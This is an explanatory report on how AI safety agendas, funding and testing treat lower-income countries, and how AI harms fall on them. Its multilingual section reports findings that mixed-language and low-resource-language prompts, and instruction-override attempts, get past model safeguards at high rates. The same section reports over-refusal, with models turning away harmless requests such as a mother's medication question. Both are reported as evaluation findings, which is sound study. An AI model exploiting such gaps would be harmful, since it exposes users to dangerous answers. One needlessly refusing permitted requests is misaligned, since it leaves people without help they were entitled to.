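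The documents also differ in subject. Bengio and colleagues limited their second edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It covers criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on jobs and threats to human autonomy. The first edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. They say they narrowed the scope partly because the United Nations panel would examine such broader concerns.

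The panel did cover most of them. Its seven subject areas include health, education, agriculture, human rights and culture. But its job is to assess evidence, and it makes no policy recommendations. The Singapore agenda, by contrast, is meant to influence where research money goes. So the document with the most authors from lower-income countries is the least directly concerned with what researchers should do next.

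Many of the same people worked on the three documents. When all three treat cyberattacks as a serious danger, for example, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent judgements would be. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the United Nations panel and sat on the Singapore steering committee. Three other members of that committee were senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, and the Singapore agenda drew on proposals from that report. Some overlap was probably unavoidable because relatively few people have the necessary expertise.

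They also rely on much the same evidence, mainly from rich, English-speaking places. The United Nations panel adds that economic studies of AI focus on advanced economies, large firms and formal employment, so policies based on them may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. Findings do not always carry over even between rich countries, so they are unlikely to be a good guide to countries such as Uganda. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 15%, in relative terms, in the occupations most exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages.

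A lack of evidence can easily keep a problem off an agenda, because the problem then attracts little of the research that would produce new evidence. The Singapore agenda recommends structured forecasts for catastrophic risks that have not yet occurred, partly because waiting for clear proof can lead people to neglect them. The same reasoning applies to a harm in Uganda that may be happening but nobody has recorded. Researchers who accept a forecast of an unprecedented biological attack can't consistently dismiss a careful estimate of wrongful loan refusals just because there is little data.

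### What peer-reviewed safety papers studied

Published papers show what researchers have done, rather than what experts recommend in agendas. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed the literature to test the impression that AI safety is mostly about human extinction. They searched two large academic databases for AI papers with terms such as "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords, then added papers connected to 11 influential ones. After screening the 2,783 candidates, they kept 383.

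They sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, which covers systems that fail when their data contain errors or unusual cases. The second most common was a lack of monitoring, which includes research on understanding why a system made a decision. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes some of the classic worries about advanced AI, such as systems that resist correction or rewrite their own code. This suggests that peer-reviewed safety research was not mainly about extinction.

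The eight types of risk describe how systems fail, not who gets hurt, so research on them doesn't necessarily deal with the problems of lower-income countries. In a medical dataset from Boston, an "outlier" might be a patient with a rare disease or an ordinary patient from Kampala. The second-rarest type was non-stationary distributions, where the conditions in which people use a system differ from those in which it was trained. A lender would face this problem if it trained a credit model on salaried workers in São Paulo and then used it on street traders in Maputo.

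The selection of papers also limits what the count can show. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers about a single application unless they had wider lessons for AI safety. This is reasonable in a review of general methods, but it could easily exclude a test of one translation tool in one African language. The search ended on 1 November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, and left out most preprints and company research. The count therefore probably understates the amount of work on frontier models, and it can't show how the field divides its effort in 2026.

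### Who pays for safety research

Funders influence research priorities more directly than the people who write research agendas, because funders decide which projects go ahead. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 grant-makers that together expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, up from at least $566 million in 2025. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder passes it to another. The total excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

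| Funder | Expected giving, 2026 | Main purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | Catastrophic risks, including those from AI |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | Biological and cyber defence, model safety, effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | Frontier AI, mostly through advice to large donors |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | Misuse, the welfare of AI systems, cooperation between them |
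| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | Safety expertise and international cooperation in Asia and Europe |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Mostly threats to humanity's survival |

Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half the total, although its $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general. In 2025 it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz also provides almost half the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 grants, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provides the rest. A handful of donors therefore have a large influence on what gets studied.

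Most of these funders look for projects themselves. Astralis doesn't accept unsolicited requests, the OpenAI Foundation offers no way to apply for AI safety money, and Longview and Macroscopic find most of their grantees through their own research. This probably favours people the funders or their advisers already know, which would put a researcher in Dakar at a disadvantage compared with one in San Francisco. Coefficient Giving does invite some proposals, including for new safety organisations, but it automatically rejects those unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. It would therefore reject a plan to check welfare software in Malawi, however many people the plan might help.

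Manifund's bulletin lists the money by funder rather than by where the work takes place, so it gives no total for lower-income countries. Astralis has the clearest regional focus, and its work in Asia extends to China. But the Asian grantee the bulletin names, the Singapore AI Safety Hub, is in a high-income country.

A donor may care a great deal about poor countries and still spend none of its AI safety money there. Coefficient Giving supports about a dozen causes, including AI safety. In October 2026, it announced that shares from its investments in AI and biosecurity companies would go by default to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for mosquito nets. This was to keep a financial interest in those companies from influencing Coefficient's work on AI policy. The foundation reports that Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the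 end of 2027, although the value of the shares is uncertain.

This is a sensible way to divide the money if mosquito nets save more lives per dollar than safety tests in Tigrinya, and that argument is a good reply to anyone who accuses such donors of indifference. But to know that nets are the better choice, a donor needs at least a rough estimate of how much harm AI causes in those countries, which the argument doesn't provide.

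### Which governments test AI together

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI, and some of these work together in an international network. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only lower-income country among them, and it has less than 1% of the population of such countries. China and India are not members.

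Kenya was also the only African country at the network's launch in San Francisco in 2024, according to the Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. The network has since changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

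The network matters because its members write guidance for independent testers around the world. In 2026 they finished their first such document, which explains how to define the purpose of a test, choose benchmarks and make results comparable. Good general methods would be as useful in Nairobi as in London. But testers who follow this guidance will examine a model in Swahili or Hausa only if someone has decided that this is the purpose of the test, and nearly all of the governments in the network have other languages to cover first.

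### Dangers that rich and poor countries share

Defenders of the current priorities can point out that many of the listed dangers also affect people in lower-income countries. The clearest case is sexual image abuse. The United Nations panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their pictures turned into sexualised deepfakes. The Singapore agenda includes this problem among its seven areas, so it is hard to argue that the agenda ignores every harm poorer countries already suffer.

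Research on cyberattacks can help people everywhere. Firefox's developers used advanced AI models to help fix 423 security flaws in the browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Anyone who installs the update benefits, whether in Toronto or Lagos. Stevens's argument about medicines developed for rich countries is even stronger for software, because software costs almost nothing to copy. The argument is weaker for people whose old phones no longer receive updates.

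It also works less well when the danger takes a different form in poorer countries. The United Nations panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa, which might use mobile-money services and local languages. Protections designed for English emails and credit cards could miss it.

Fraud is also less prominent in some agendas than in others. Bengio and colleagues discuss criminal uses of AI-generated content at the start of their chapter on risks, but note that little systematic data exists on how common or severe such crimes are. The Singapore agenda mentions scams only in passing, mainly as something the public should learn to recognise.

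More research may not be the main need even where a listed danger clearly affects lower-income countries. The Singapore agenda describes the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse images as comparatively mature. It identifies the main obstacles as companies not using the available methods or following common standards, and users being able to remove the safeguards from models they download. Getting companies to use existing protections may therefore help the 1.2 million children more than funding further research.

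## Do AI safeguards work worse in the languages of lower-income countries?

AI safeguards usually work worse in the languages of lower-income countries, but the gap varies widely. In some of the most advanced models it is too small to detect, while some of the separate filters that screen users' requests do little better than chance in African languages. Where safeguards are weak, a model may give harmful answers more often, refuse harmless requests more often, or give false or garbled answers.

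A country's income only roughly predicts how weak AI safeguards are in its languages. Mandarin, Spanish and Portuguese are major languages of lower-income countries but, unlike Hausa and Tigrinya, have plenty of text for training. In some tests, safeguards also work worse in Japanese and Korean than in English, even though Japan and South Korea are rich.

### Why English safety training may not carry over

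Developers usually train a language model in two stages. The model first learns from a huge collection of text. Then people or other models rate its answers, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Much of a model's safety training happens in this second stage.

Both stages of training favour English. English made up nearly 93% of the training text of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, according to Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*. Arabic has about 335 million speakers but accounts for less than 0.5% of web content. For the second stage, developers often rely on a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. In low-resource languages, reward models chose correctly only 49–50% of the time, no better than chance. Ratings this unreliable can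 teach a model very little about which answers are dangerous in a language such as Hausa.

Models break text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common English word is often a single token, while a word in another script may be split into several. Many companies charge by the token, so people who write in non-Latin scripts can pay up to 5.6 times as much for an equivalent conversation. This splitting may also make it harder for a model to apply what it learned about a dangerous English word to the same word in Amharic.

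Many developers add a guard model, a separate filter that classifies requests or answers as safe or unsafe. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) lists one that covers 17 languages and another that covers 119, but notes that their multilingual training data are largely machine-translated from English. A filter trained on such data might learn the Yoruba word for "bomb" but not a Nigerian ethnic insult that has no English equivalent.

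People in many countries mix languages within a sentence, such as Hindi and English, and safety training rarely covers this. Fixes made in one language after training may also not carry over to others. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers corrected a model's facts in English and found that the corrections often failed to appear in Hindi, Tamil and Kannada.

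Few researchers study these problems. Lucas and colleagues found that 189 of 207 safety studies dealt only or mainly with English. They searched only English-language publications, so they probably missed some work on other languages, but only a large number of missed studies would change the overall finding. The Singapore agenda also gives the subject little space.

### Harmful answers

Banerjee and colleagues report that open models gave harmful answers to about 9% of dangerous requests in English and about 69% of those that mixed languages. In some Arabic and Hindi cases, the figure was above 90%. These figures come from the team's earlier work. The researchers rewrote the requests themselves, so the rates for ordinary users could be quite different, but the team found the same weakness in mixed-language text that real users had written.

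Government testers found a much smaller gap. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by members of the international network that includes Kenya. They gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. On average, human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in every language were within about 10–15% of the English result.

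English was not always the safest language. On privacy, one model gave acceptable answers about 14% less often in English than in its best other language. Both models were weakest against attempts to override their instructions. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of them responded acceptably to these attempts only about half the time. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on some kinds of harm. A Kenyan user's safety may therefore depend more on which model they choose than on whether they write in Kiswahili or English.

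*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a smaller test of Llama 3.1 8B, a model that can run on a laptop. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English. It gave 35 unsafe answers (9.3%) to 375 requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain because a true English rate as high as 4% could still have produced no unsafe answers in 75 requests.

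Another AI model judged those answers instead of people who speak the languages. This is common because human reviewers are expensive, but it can introduce errors as large as the gap being measured. In the governments' joint test, the AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 15.0% of answers in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese. One Kiswahili answer began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), yet the judge did not count it as a refusal.

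Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) used human testers instead. In late 2024 it ran a red-teaming exercise, in which testers look for ways to make a system fail, and asked participants to behave like ordinary users rather than attackers. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts from nine Asian countries tested four models for cultural bias: Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Aya 23 and SEA-LION. Six of the countries were lower-income: China, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam. An online round added 308 participants and a tenth language, Tamil.

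During the in-person event, reviewers confirmed bias in 927 of the 1,380 answers that testers had flagged in regional languages (67.2%), and in 408 of the 829 flagged in English (49.2%). In one case, a model told a user in Malay that women were more likely than men to fall for online scams. Results were worse than in English for every regional language except Mandarin and Hindi.

These percentages leave out all the answers that nobody flagged, so they are not failure rates. The exercise also used different prompts and reviewers for each language. A strict reviewer in Bangkok and a lenient one in Singapore could produce a gap even if the models were equally biased in Thai and English. IMDA treats the results as indicative. They are good evidence that ordinary questions can produce biased answers in Asian languages, but weak evidence of how much more often this happens than in English.

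The clearest failures are in guard models, which filter out unsafe prompts. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested them in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Wolof, with about 1,000 prompts in each. Three native speakers labelled each prompt as safe or unsafe. Nearly half of the guard models scored 53.1% or less on F1, which penalises both missed dangers and false alarms. Random guessing would score about 50%, because the prompts were split about evenly between safe and unsafe. A company that installed one of these low-scoring models for its Hausa-speaking customers would get almost no protection from it.

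### Harmless requests refused

A model can also fail by refusing legitimate questions. If a mother asks in Yoruba how many tablets would be dangerous for her child, the model may mistake her question for a threat and refuse to answer. She may have fewer other sources of advice than a mother in London.

In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), one model refused 6.4% of 250 harmless requests in English but between 13.0% and 23.7% in 11 other languages, while its refusals of harmful requests stayed largely stable. A second model refused 94% of 100 harmful requests in English but only 74% in Turkish. Averaging harmful answers and needless refusals into one score would obscure the difference between these two problems.

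Some models limit harmful answers by refusing many requests, including harmless ones. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gave harmful answers about 1% of the time or less, but refused 32–45% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Qwen3.5-27B avoided this trade-off on one of the tests, where it rarely gave harmful answers and refused few harmless requests.

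Safeguards can also be inconsistent across languages without being consistently too strict or too lenient. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) gave models the same prompts in 12 South Asian languages, which together have more than 1.2 billion speakers. The safety judgements agreed across languages for only 12.8% of prompts. Some models refused harmless requests while others let unsafe text through, so the low agreement shows that the safeguards were unpredictable but not how dangerous the responses were.

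### False and mistranslated answers

The Tigrinya translation that turned antibiotics into insecticides is a different kind of failure, because nobody had asked for anything dangerous. Training a model to refuse harmful requests would not have helped. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took the case from *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (2025), by Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues. The panel warns that such errors can be life-threatening, but it gives examples rather than an error rate, so the case doesn't show how often Tigrinya speakers encounter them.

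Comparisons between languages suggest that serious translation errors are more common in languages with less written text. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) describes an earlier study of translated hospital discharge instructions. ChatGPT and Google Translate did about as well as professional translators in Spanish and Portuguese, but made significantly more clinically important errors in Haitian Creole.

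Researchers often check a translation by translating it back into English and comparing it with the original, but this can miss mistakes. A translation that leaves difficult medical terms in English would pass easily, although a patient who reads only Haitian Creole might not understand it.

In the governments' joint test, invented or meaningless answers were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. When a model was asked in Telugu whether one named person was another's parent, it produced an incoherent story about a film star. Kenyan reviewers saw answers that repeated the question, switched to English or were off topic.

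AI translation can still be useful. The United Nations panel reports that health workers in Rwanda responded positively to an AI tool that translated to and from Kinyarwanda. The panel advises against using AI for high-stakes work in a language until someone has adapted and tested it for that language and setting.

### Will better models close the gap?

One objection to funding research on this problem is that general progress in AI will solve it. If a more capable model works almost as well in Hausa as in English, it should also detect a dangerous request in Hausa.

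*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) provides some support for this. It gave 14 models 670 prompts in English and the same number in each of three other languages, then published safety scores from 0 to 1 for English and for all four languages together. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall. Because English prompts make up a quarter of the total, its average for the other three languages works out to (4 × 0.53 − 0.65) ÷ 3, or 0.49.

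| Model | English | Other three languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the Llama, Gemini and Claude families, the more capable model had a smaller gap between languages, and the two best models had none. GPT-4o also had no gap, because it did about equally badly in every language. The two best models' perfect scores may mean that the test was too easy to reveal a difference, and it covered only four of the more than 7,000 languages that people speak.

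*AfriGuard* is a harder test of the objection because it covers languages with much less available text. Its results count against the objection, because the models that recognised unsafe requests more reliably often had larger gaps between English and the African languages. A larger filter was not always better either, as ShieldGemma's 9-billion-parameter version did better in African languages than the version three times as large.

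The largest apparent improvement is misleading because it compares failure rates that were measured differently. In 2023, researchers found that GPT-4's safeguards failed on less than 1% of unsafe requests in English but on 79% in low-resource languages. The figure for Llama is 9.3%. The 79% counts a request as a failure if the safeguards failed in any one of several languages, while the 9.3% is an average over individual answers. The two figures also come from different models and different questions. Even if the decline is real, *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* suggests that two more years of multilingual safety training explain it, which would mean that dedicated work succeeded and would be no reason to stop it.

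Azime and colleagues found that models often answered unsafe requests instead of refusing them, but wrote too poorly for the answers to be useful. If such a model gets better at Wolof without learning when to refuse, its answers could start to help someone who wants to do harm.

Dedicated research has improved safeguards with fairly few resources. Azime and colleagues used their African data to train small guard models that performed as well as models up to 30 times larger. Banerjee and colleagues report that adjusting about 3% of a model's parameters made it safer in all ten languages tested. These improvements matter most for small, cheap models, which a clinic or start-up with little money is more likely to use than the most advanced ones.

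Improvements in the best models may therefore narrow the gap in some languages for people who can use those models, but they don't justify neglecting everyone else. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 135 countries and jurisdictions, found that governments recognise the need for AI in local languages but don't require developers to provide it.

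Repeating the same test on each new generation of models would give a clearer answer. Singapore followed its first exercise with a second, but IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that the second examined leaks of private data instead of cultural bias.

### Failure rates without exposure

Estimating how many people a failure reaches requires the number of dangerous requests as well as an accurate failure rate. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 1% of dangerous requests in English and 10% in Hausa. If it receives a million such requests in English and 20,000 in Hausa, it gives 10,000 harmful answers in English and 2,000 in Hausa. English accounts for most of the harmful answers, even though each Hausa request is ten times as likely to produce one.

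When a safeguard fails in one language, people who don't speak it can also be harmed. For example, a fraudster could use a harmful answer in Hausa against someone in the United States who speaks only English. Many people in Nigeria and Kenya also use AI in English, so tests in Hausa or Kiswahili measure only part of the risk they face.

How much harm each failure causes is even less certain. Researchers choose difficult test prompts, and an AI model wrote the ones in *AfriGuard*, so the prompts may not resemble what people really ask. A failure rate also counts a biased remark the same as a wrong dose, so an estimate in DALYs would require knowing what happened to the people who received the failed answers.

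AI companies have some of the missing information in their records of how people use their products. But the United Nations panel notes that the companies have no common standard for analysing those records while protecting privacy. For open models that people download and run themselves, the developer may have no records.

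## Which other AI harms fall more heavily on lower-income countries?

Some AI harms other than language failures probably fall more heavily on lower-income countries. The evidence is fairly good for wrongful automated welfare decisions and for violence spread through social media, contradictory for fraud, and thin for the loss of outsourced jobs. All these harms also happen in rich countries, so a case from Kenya or India doesn't show that poorer countries bear more than their share.

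A harm is concentrated in lower-income countries if the average person there loses more to it than the average person in a rich country. That loss depends on three things:

harm per person = exposure × likelihood of failure × severity

Exposure is the share of people a system can affect, whether or not they use it. A harm can be concentrated in poorer countries only if at least one of the three factors is higher there, but a low value of one factor can cancel out a high value of another.

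Suppose a lending app assesses half of all adults in a rich country each year and wrongly refuses 1% of them, at a cost of one day's income each. The average loss is 0.5 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.005 days of income per adult. In a poorer country, the app assesses only a fifth of adults but wrongly refuses 4% of them, at a cost of three days' income each. The average loss there is 0.2 × 0.04 × 3 = 0.024 days of income per adult, almost five times as much, even though the app assesses a smaller share of adults.

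Counting victims can't replace this calculation. Lower-income countries have most of the world's people, so more than four in five victims would live there even if the harm were spread evenly.

### Fraud and mobile money

Mobile money lets people without a bank account store and send money by phone, and it gives criminals in Africa a target that is much less common in rich countries. In the survey for INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), 97% of the 36 African countries that replied reported mobile-money fraud. This is good evidence that the crime is widespread, but the figure does not show how many cases each country had.

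Criminals in Kenya obtained more than 123,000 fraudulent SIM cards in 2025 and stole an estimated $3.8 million from mobile wallets. In a typical SIM swap, the criminal gets a phone company to move the victim's number to a new card, then uses the number to get into the victim's account. The average loss is about $31 per card, which is roughly five days of average Kenyan income, or ten days' spending for someone living on $3 a day.

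Scam losses are large relative to the economy in some lower-income countries, although victims in rich countries lose more money each time. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *International Scammers Steal Over $1 Trillion in 12 Months* (2024) reports a survey that put total losses at 4.2% of gross domestic product (GDP) in Pakistan, 3.6% in Kenya and 3.4% in South Africa. The United Nations Development Programme's *Countering Digital Scams* gives a higher figure of 10 to 11% of GDP for some developing countries. American victims in the Alliance's survey lost an average of $3,520, about two weeks of average American income.

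These percentages are hard to reconcile with other estimates, so they don't clearly show that fraud is concentrated in poorer countries. Losses of 3.6% in Kenya and 3.4% in South Africa would total about $18 billion, while INTERPOL estimates that cybercrime cost all of Africa at least $5 billion in 2025. INTERPOL's figure is a minimum and is based on a different definition, but the gap is so large that at least one of the estimates is probably badly wrong.

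Survey estimates of fraud losses are fragile because a few answers can determine the total. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Measuring What Matters* explains the calculation using France, where 129 of 2,410 people surveyed said they had lost money. The alliance scaled this up to 2.9 million adults and multiplied by an average loss of €1,573, for a total of about €4.6 billion. If one of the 129 had falsely reported losing €200,000, the total would have almost doubled.

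In 2026 the alliance began asking people to confirm large losses, and it now excludes any loss greater than a year's household income unless the person can explain it. The percentages for Pakistan, Kenya and South Africa predate these checks. More recent estimates show a smaller difference between places:

| Place | Adults who lost money in a year | Estimated losses |
|---|---|---|
| 13 Asian markets | 9% | $136.5 billion |
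| United States | 6% | $68 billion |
| France | 5% | about €4.6 billion |

The American figures come from Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026), which used a different survey. The Asian average combines places with very different incomes, so it is only weak evidence that people in poorer countries are more likely to lose money. The American loss is about 0.2% of the economy, close to the share that INTERPOL's minimum would imply for Africa.

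Reported losses in Africa rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, and the number of identified victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. The average loss per victim stayed at about $5,500. The 2024 figures closely match those INTERPOL published for Operation Serengeti, a police operation that year, so part of the increase may reflect more police work rather than more crime.

It is also unclear how much of this fraud AI causes. INTERPOL (2026) says that AI enables 55% of reported cybercrime in Africa. Criminals use it to write convincing emails, clone voices and create false identities that combine real and invented personal details. But if AI played a part in 55 of 100 frauds, and 45 of those would have succeeded without it, then AI caused ten frauds. SIM swapping needs no AI, and Tanzania reported 19% fewer mobile fraud attempts after it enforced SIM registration more strictly.

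AI is therefore making an existing crime worse, and the losses probably hurt more where people have little to fall back on. The evidence doesn't establish that people in lower-income countries are more likely to be victims.

### Welfare, identity and credit decisions

The government of the Indian state of Telangana used software called Samagra Vedika to combine official records and find households too well off for subsidised food. A 2024 investigation by Al Jazeera and the Reporters' Collective described how a rickshaw puller's family lost its ration card because the system wrongly matched him to a car owner with a similar name.

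The state cancelled nearly 1.9 million cards between 2014 and 2019. India's Supreme Court later ordered it to recheck the cancellations, and officials found that 15,471 (7.5%) of the first 205,734 applicants they reviewed were eligible. This court-ordered review is much stronger evidence than a single family's story. The error rate among people who never asked for a review could be higher or lower, and the software may not have caused every mistake.

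Identity checks can exclude people too. In the Indian state of Jharkhand, the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar ran a randomised trial of fingerprint checks in a food programme with 15 million beneficiaries. The checks did not reduce theft on their own, and they cut the food received by 10% for people who had not previously registered an identity number. Fingerprint matching is far simpler than a chatbot, but families who lose food are harmed whichever technology is responsible.

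Rich countries have made similar mistakes. Australia's Robodebt scheme used crude income averaging to issue unlawful welfare debts to hundreds of thousands of people. The clearest difference is that the harm can be more severe in poorer countries, where losing subsidised grain can leave a very poor household without enough to eat. It is uncertain whether error rates are also higher there, because few governments publish them.

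Automation can also reduce exclusion. When Togo used phone data and machine learning to find poor people for emergency payments during the pandemic, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) estimated that the method wrongly excluded 4–21% fewer people than the government's options for targeting aid by area. A full register of households would have done better, but Togo didn't have one.

Orembo offers no figures to support her example of credit-scoring systems that exclude informal workers. A human bank clerk might well refuse an informal trader too. AI would cause a new harm if it replaced a lender who knew the trader, but might help if it replaced a bank that required payslips.

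### Safeguards that depend on courts and journalists

Orembo points out that many AI safety rules assume somebody can act on what a company discloses. Disclosure can stop harm only indirectly, because, in her words, "the surrounding institutions convert disclosure into consequences".

A rule that requires companies to disclose their software's errors may protect people in one country but not in another, even if companies obey it in both. For example, a lender might disclose that its software wrongly refuses one applicant in 20. In a country with strong institutions, a journalist may report the figure, a regulator may demand the records, and a court may order compensation. The lender knows this, so it has a reason to fix the software before publishing. Where the regulator has no technical staff and a lawsuit costs more than the loan, the same disclosure may change nothing.

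Some countries don't have the disclosure rule. According to INTERPOL, only Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Mauritius require organisations to disclose data breaches within 72 hours, and Ghana requires it within 24. In the same survey, 89% of respondents described underreporting as a problem. The reasons they gave included weak forensic skills and uncertainty about the law.

Orembo thinks dependence on foreign testing makes this worse. Safety institutes usually examine unreleased models through voluntary agreements with the companies that make them. A government without such an agreement has to rely on tests done elsewhere, which may not cover its own institutions or conditions.

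Orembo explains persuasively how the same failure can do more damage in one place than another, but income is only a rough guide to whether institutions work. India's Supreme Court intervened in Telangana, while Robodebt ran for years in Australia, which has well-funded regulators and a free press. Orembo also doesn't compare how often people in richer and poorer countries get automated decisions corrected, which would be the most direct test of her claim.

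### Outsourced service jobs

The Philippines is more exposed than most countries to the automation of customer service. Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.8 million people in 2024, nearly 4% of its workers. The United States had about 2.8 million customer service representatives, less than 2% of its workers. India's technology and outsourcing industry is much larger than the Philippines' but employs about 1% of Indian workers, so the risk is concentrated in particular countries rather than spread across lower-income countries. These comparisons are approximate because the Philippine and Indian totals include programmers and other staff.

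Losing such a job may also harm workers more in the Philippines than in the United States. The Philippine national insurance scheme pays half of a worker's insured salary for at most two months, whereas most American states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks.

There is less evidence that AI has already destroyed many of these jobs. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their employer introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced improved the most. If the number of customer problems stayed the same, the employer would need about 13% fewer agents (1 − 1 ÷ 1.15). But cheaper support could lead companies to offer more of it. The assistant in the study used a model far weaker than those of 2026.

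Company announcements are less reliable. In 2024 the Swedish payments firm Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents, but the following year it began recruiting human agents again. This anecdote covers only one company and doesn't show how many workers lost their jobs in any country.

Global job totals wouldn't settle the question either, because gains in one country can offset losses in another. *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026) asks the United Nations panel to examine whether AI's economic gains come from replacing workers or from making them more productive, and who bears the cost. The Philippines' exposure is well documented, but so far the harm has mostly been forecast, not observed.

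### Data labellers and content moderators

AI companies need people to label examples of violence, abuse and hate so that software can learn to recognise them. In 2023 *Time* reported that workers in Kenya had labelled graphic descriptions of sexual abuse for OpenAI, through the outsourcing firm Sama, for take-home pay of about $1.32 to $2 an hour. The labels helped to build a filter to make ChatGPT safer for its users, but the work may have harmed the labellers.

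The best-known medical evidence concerns Facebook moderators in Kenya. *The Guardian* reported in 2024 that a psychiatrist had examined 144 of the 185 moderators suing Facebook's owner Meta and its contractor. He diagnosed all 144 with post-traumatic stress disorder, and 81% of them had severe or extremely severe symptoms.

These medical diagnoses were submitted to a court that had not yet ruled on whether the work caused the injuries. Everyone examined was part of the lawsuit and had volunteered for assessment, so the results can't show how common the disorder is among moderators in general. Still, watching killings and child abuse for a living probably contributed to their condition.

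Moderators in rich countries suffer similar injuries. Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle a case covering more than 11,000 moderators in the United States. Without comparable medical surveys, we cannot tell whether the work injures a larger share of moderators in Kenya. The number of people exposed in each country depends on where companies hire, and low wages are one reason they hire in Kenya. How badly moderators are harmed depends partly on treatment and compensation. American moderators could get both from the settlement while the Kenyan case was still in court.

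AI's role also differs between the two jobs. Social media companies would need moderators even without AI, and better software could spare people from seeing some of the worst material. The job of labelling abuse to train a model, however, exists only because someone is building the model. The harm from either job is tiny when averaged over Kenya's whole population, so a comparison of national burdens would barely reflect what may be a very dangerous occupation.

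### Ranking systems and violence in Myanmar

In August 2017, Myanmar's military began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. Médecins Sans Frontières estimated from surveys in refugee camps that at least 6,700 Rohingya died violently in the first month.

Hate speech against the Rohingya spread widely on Facebook, which for many people in Myanmar was practically the whole internet. Facebook's automated ranking chose which posts people saw, and it tended to show posts that provoked strong reactions to more people. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in 2018 that social media had played a significant role in spreading hatred. The mission relied on interviews, documents and an examination of posts, which can show how hatred spread but not how many deaths a different ranking system would have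 prevented.

The military committed the violence, and the Rohingya had been persecuted for decades, so Facebook's ranking at most worsened an existing danger. But even a small contribution could matter a great deal. If each of the 6,700 deaths took away 50 years of life, the total is 335,000 DALYs, and a 1% contribution would be 3,350 DALYs.

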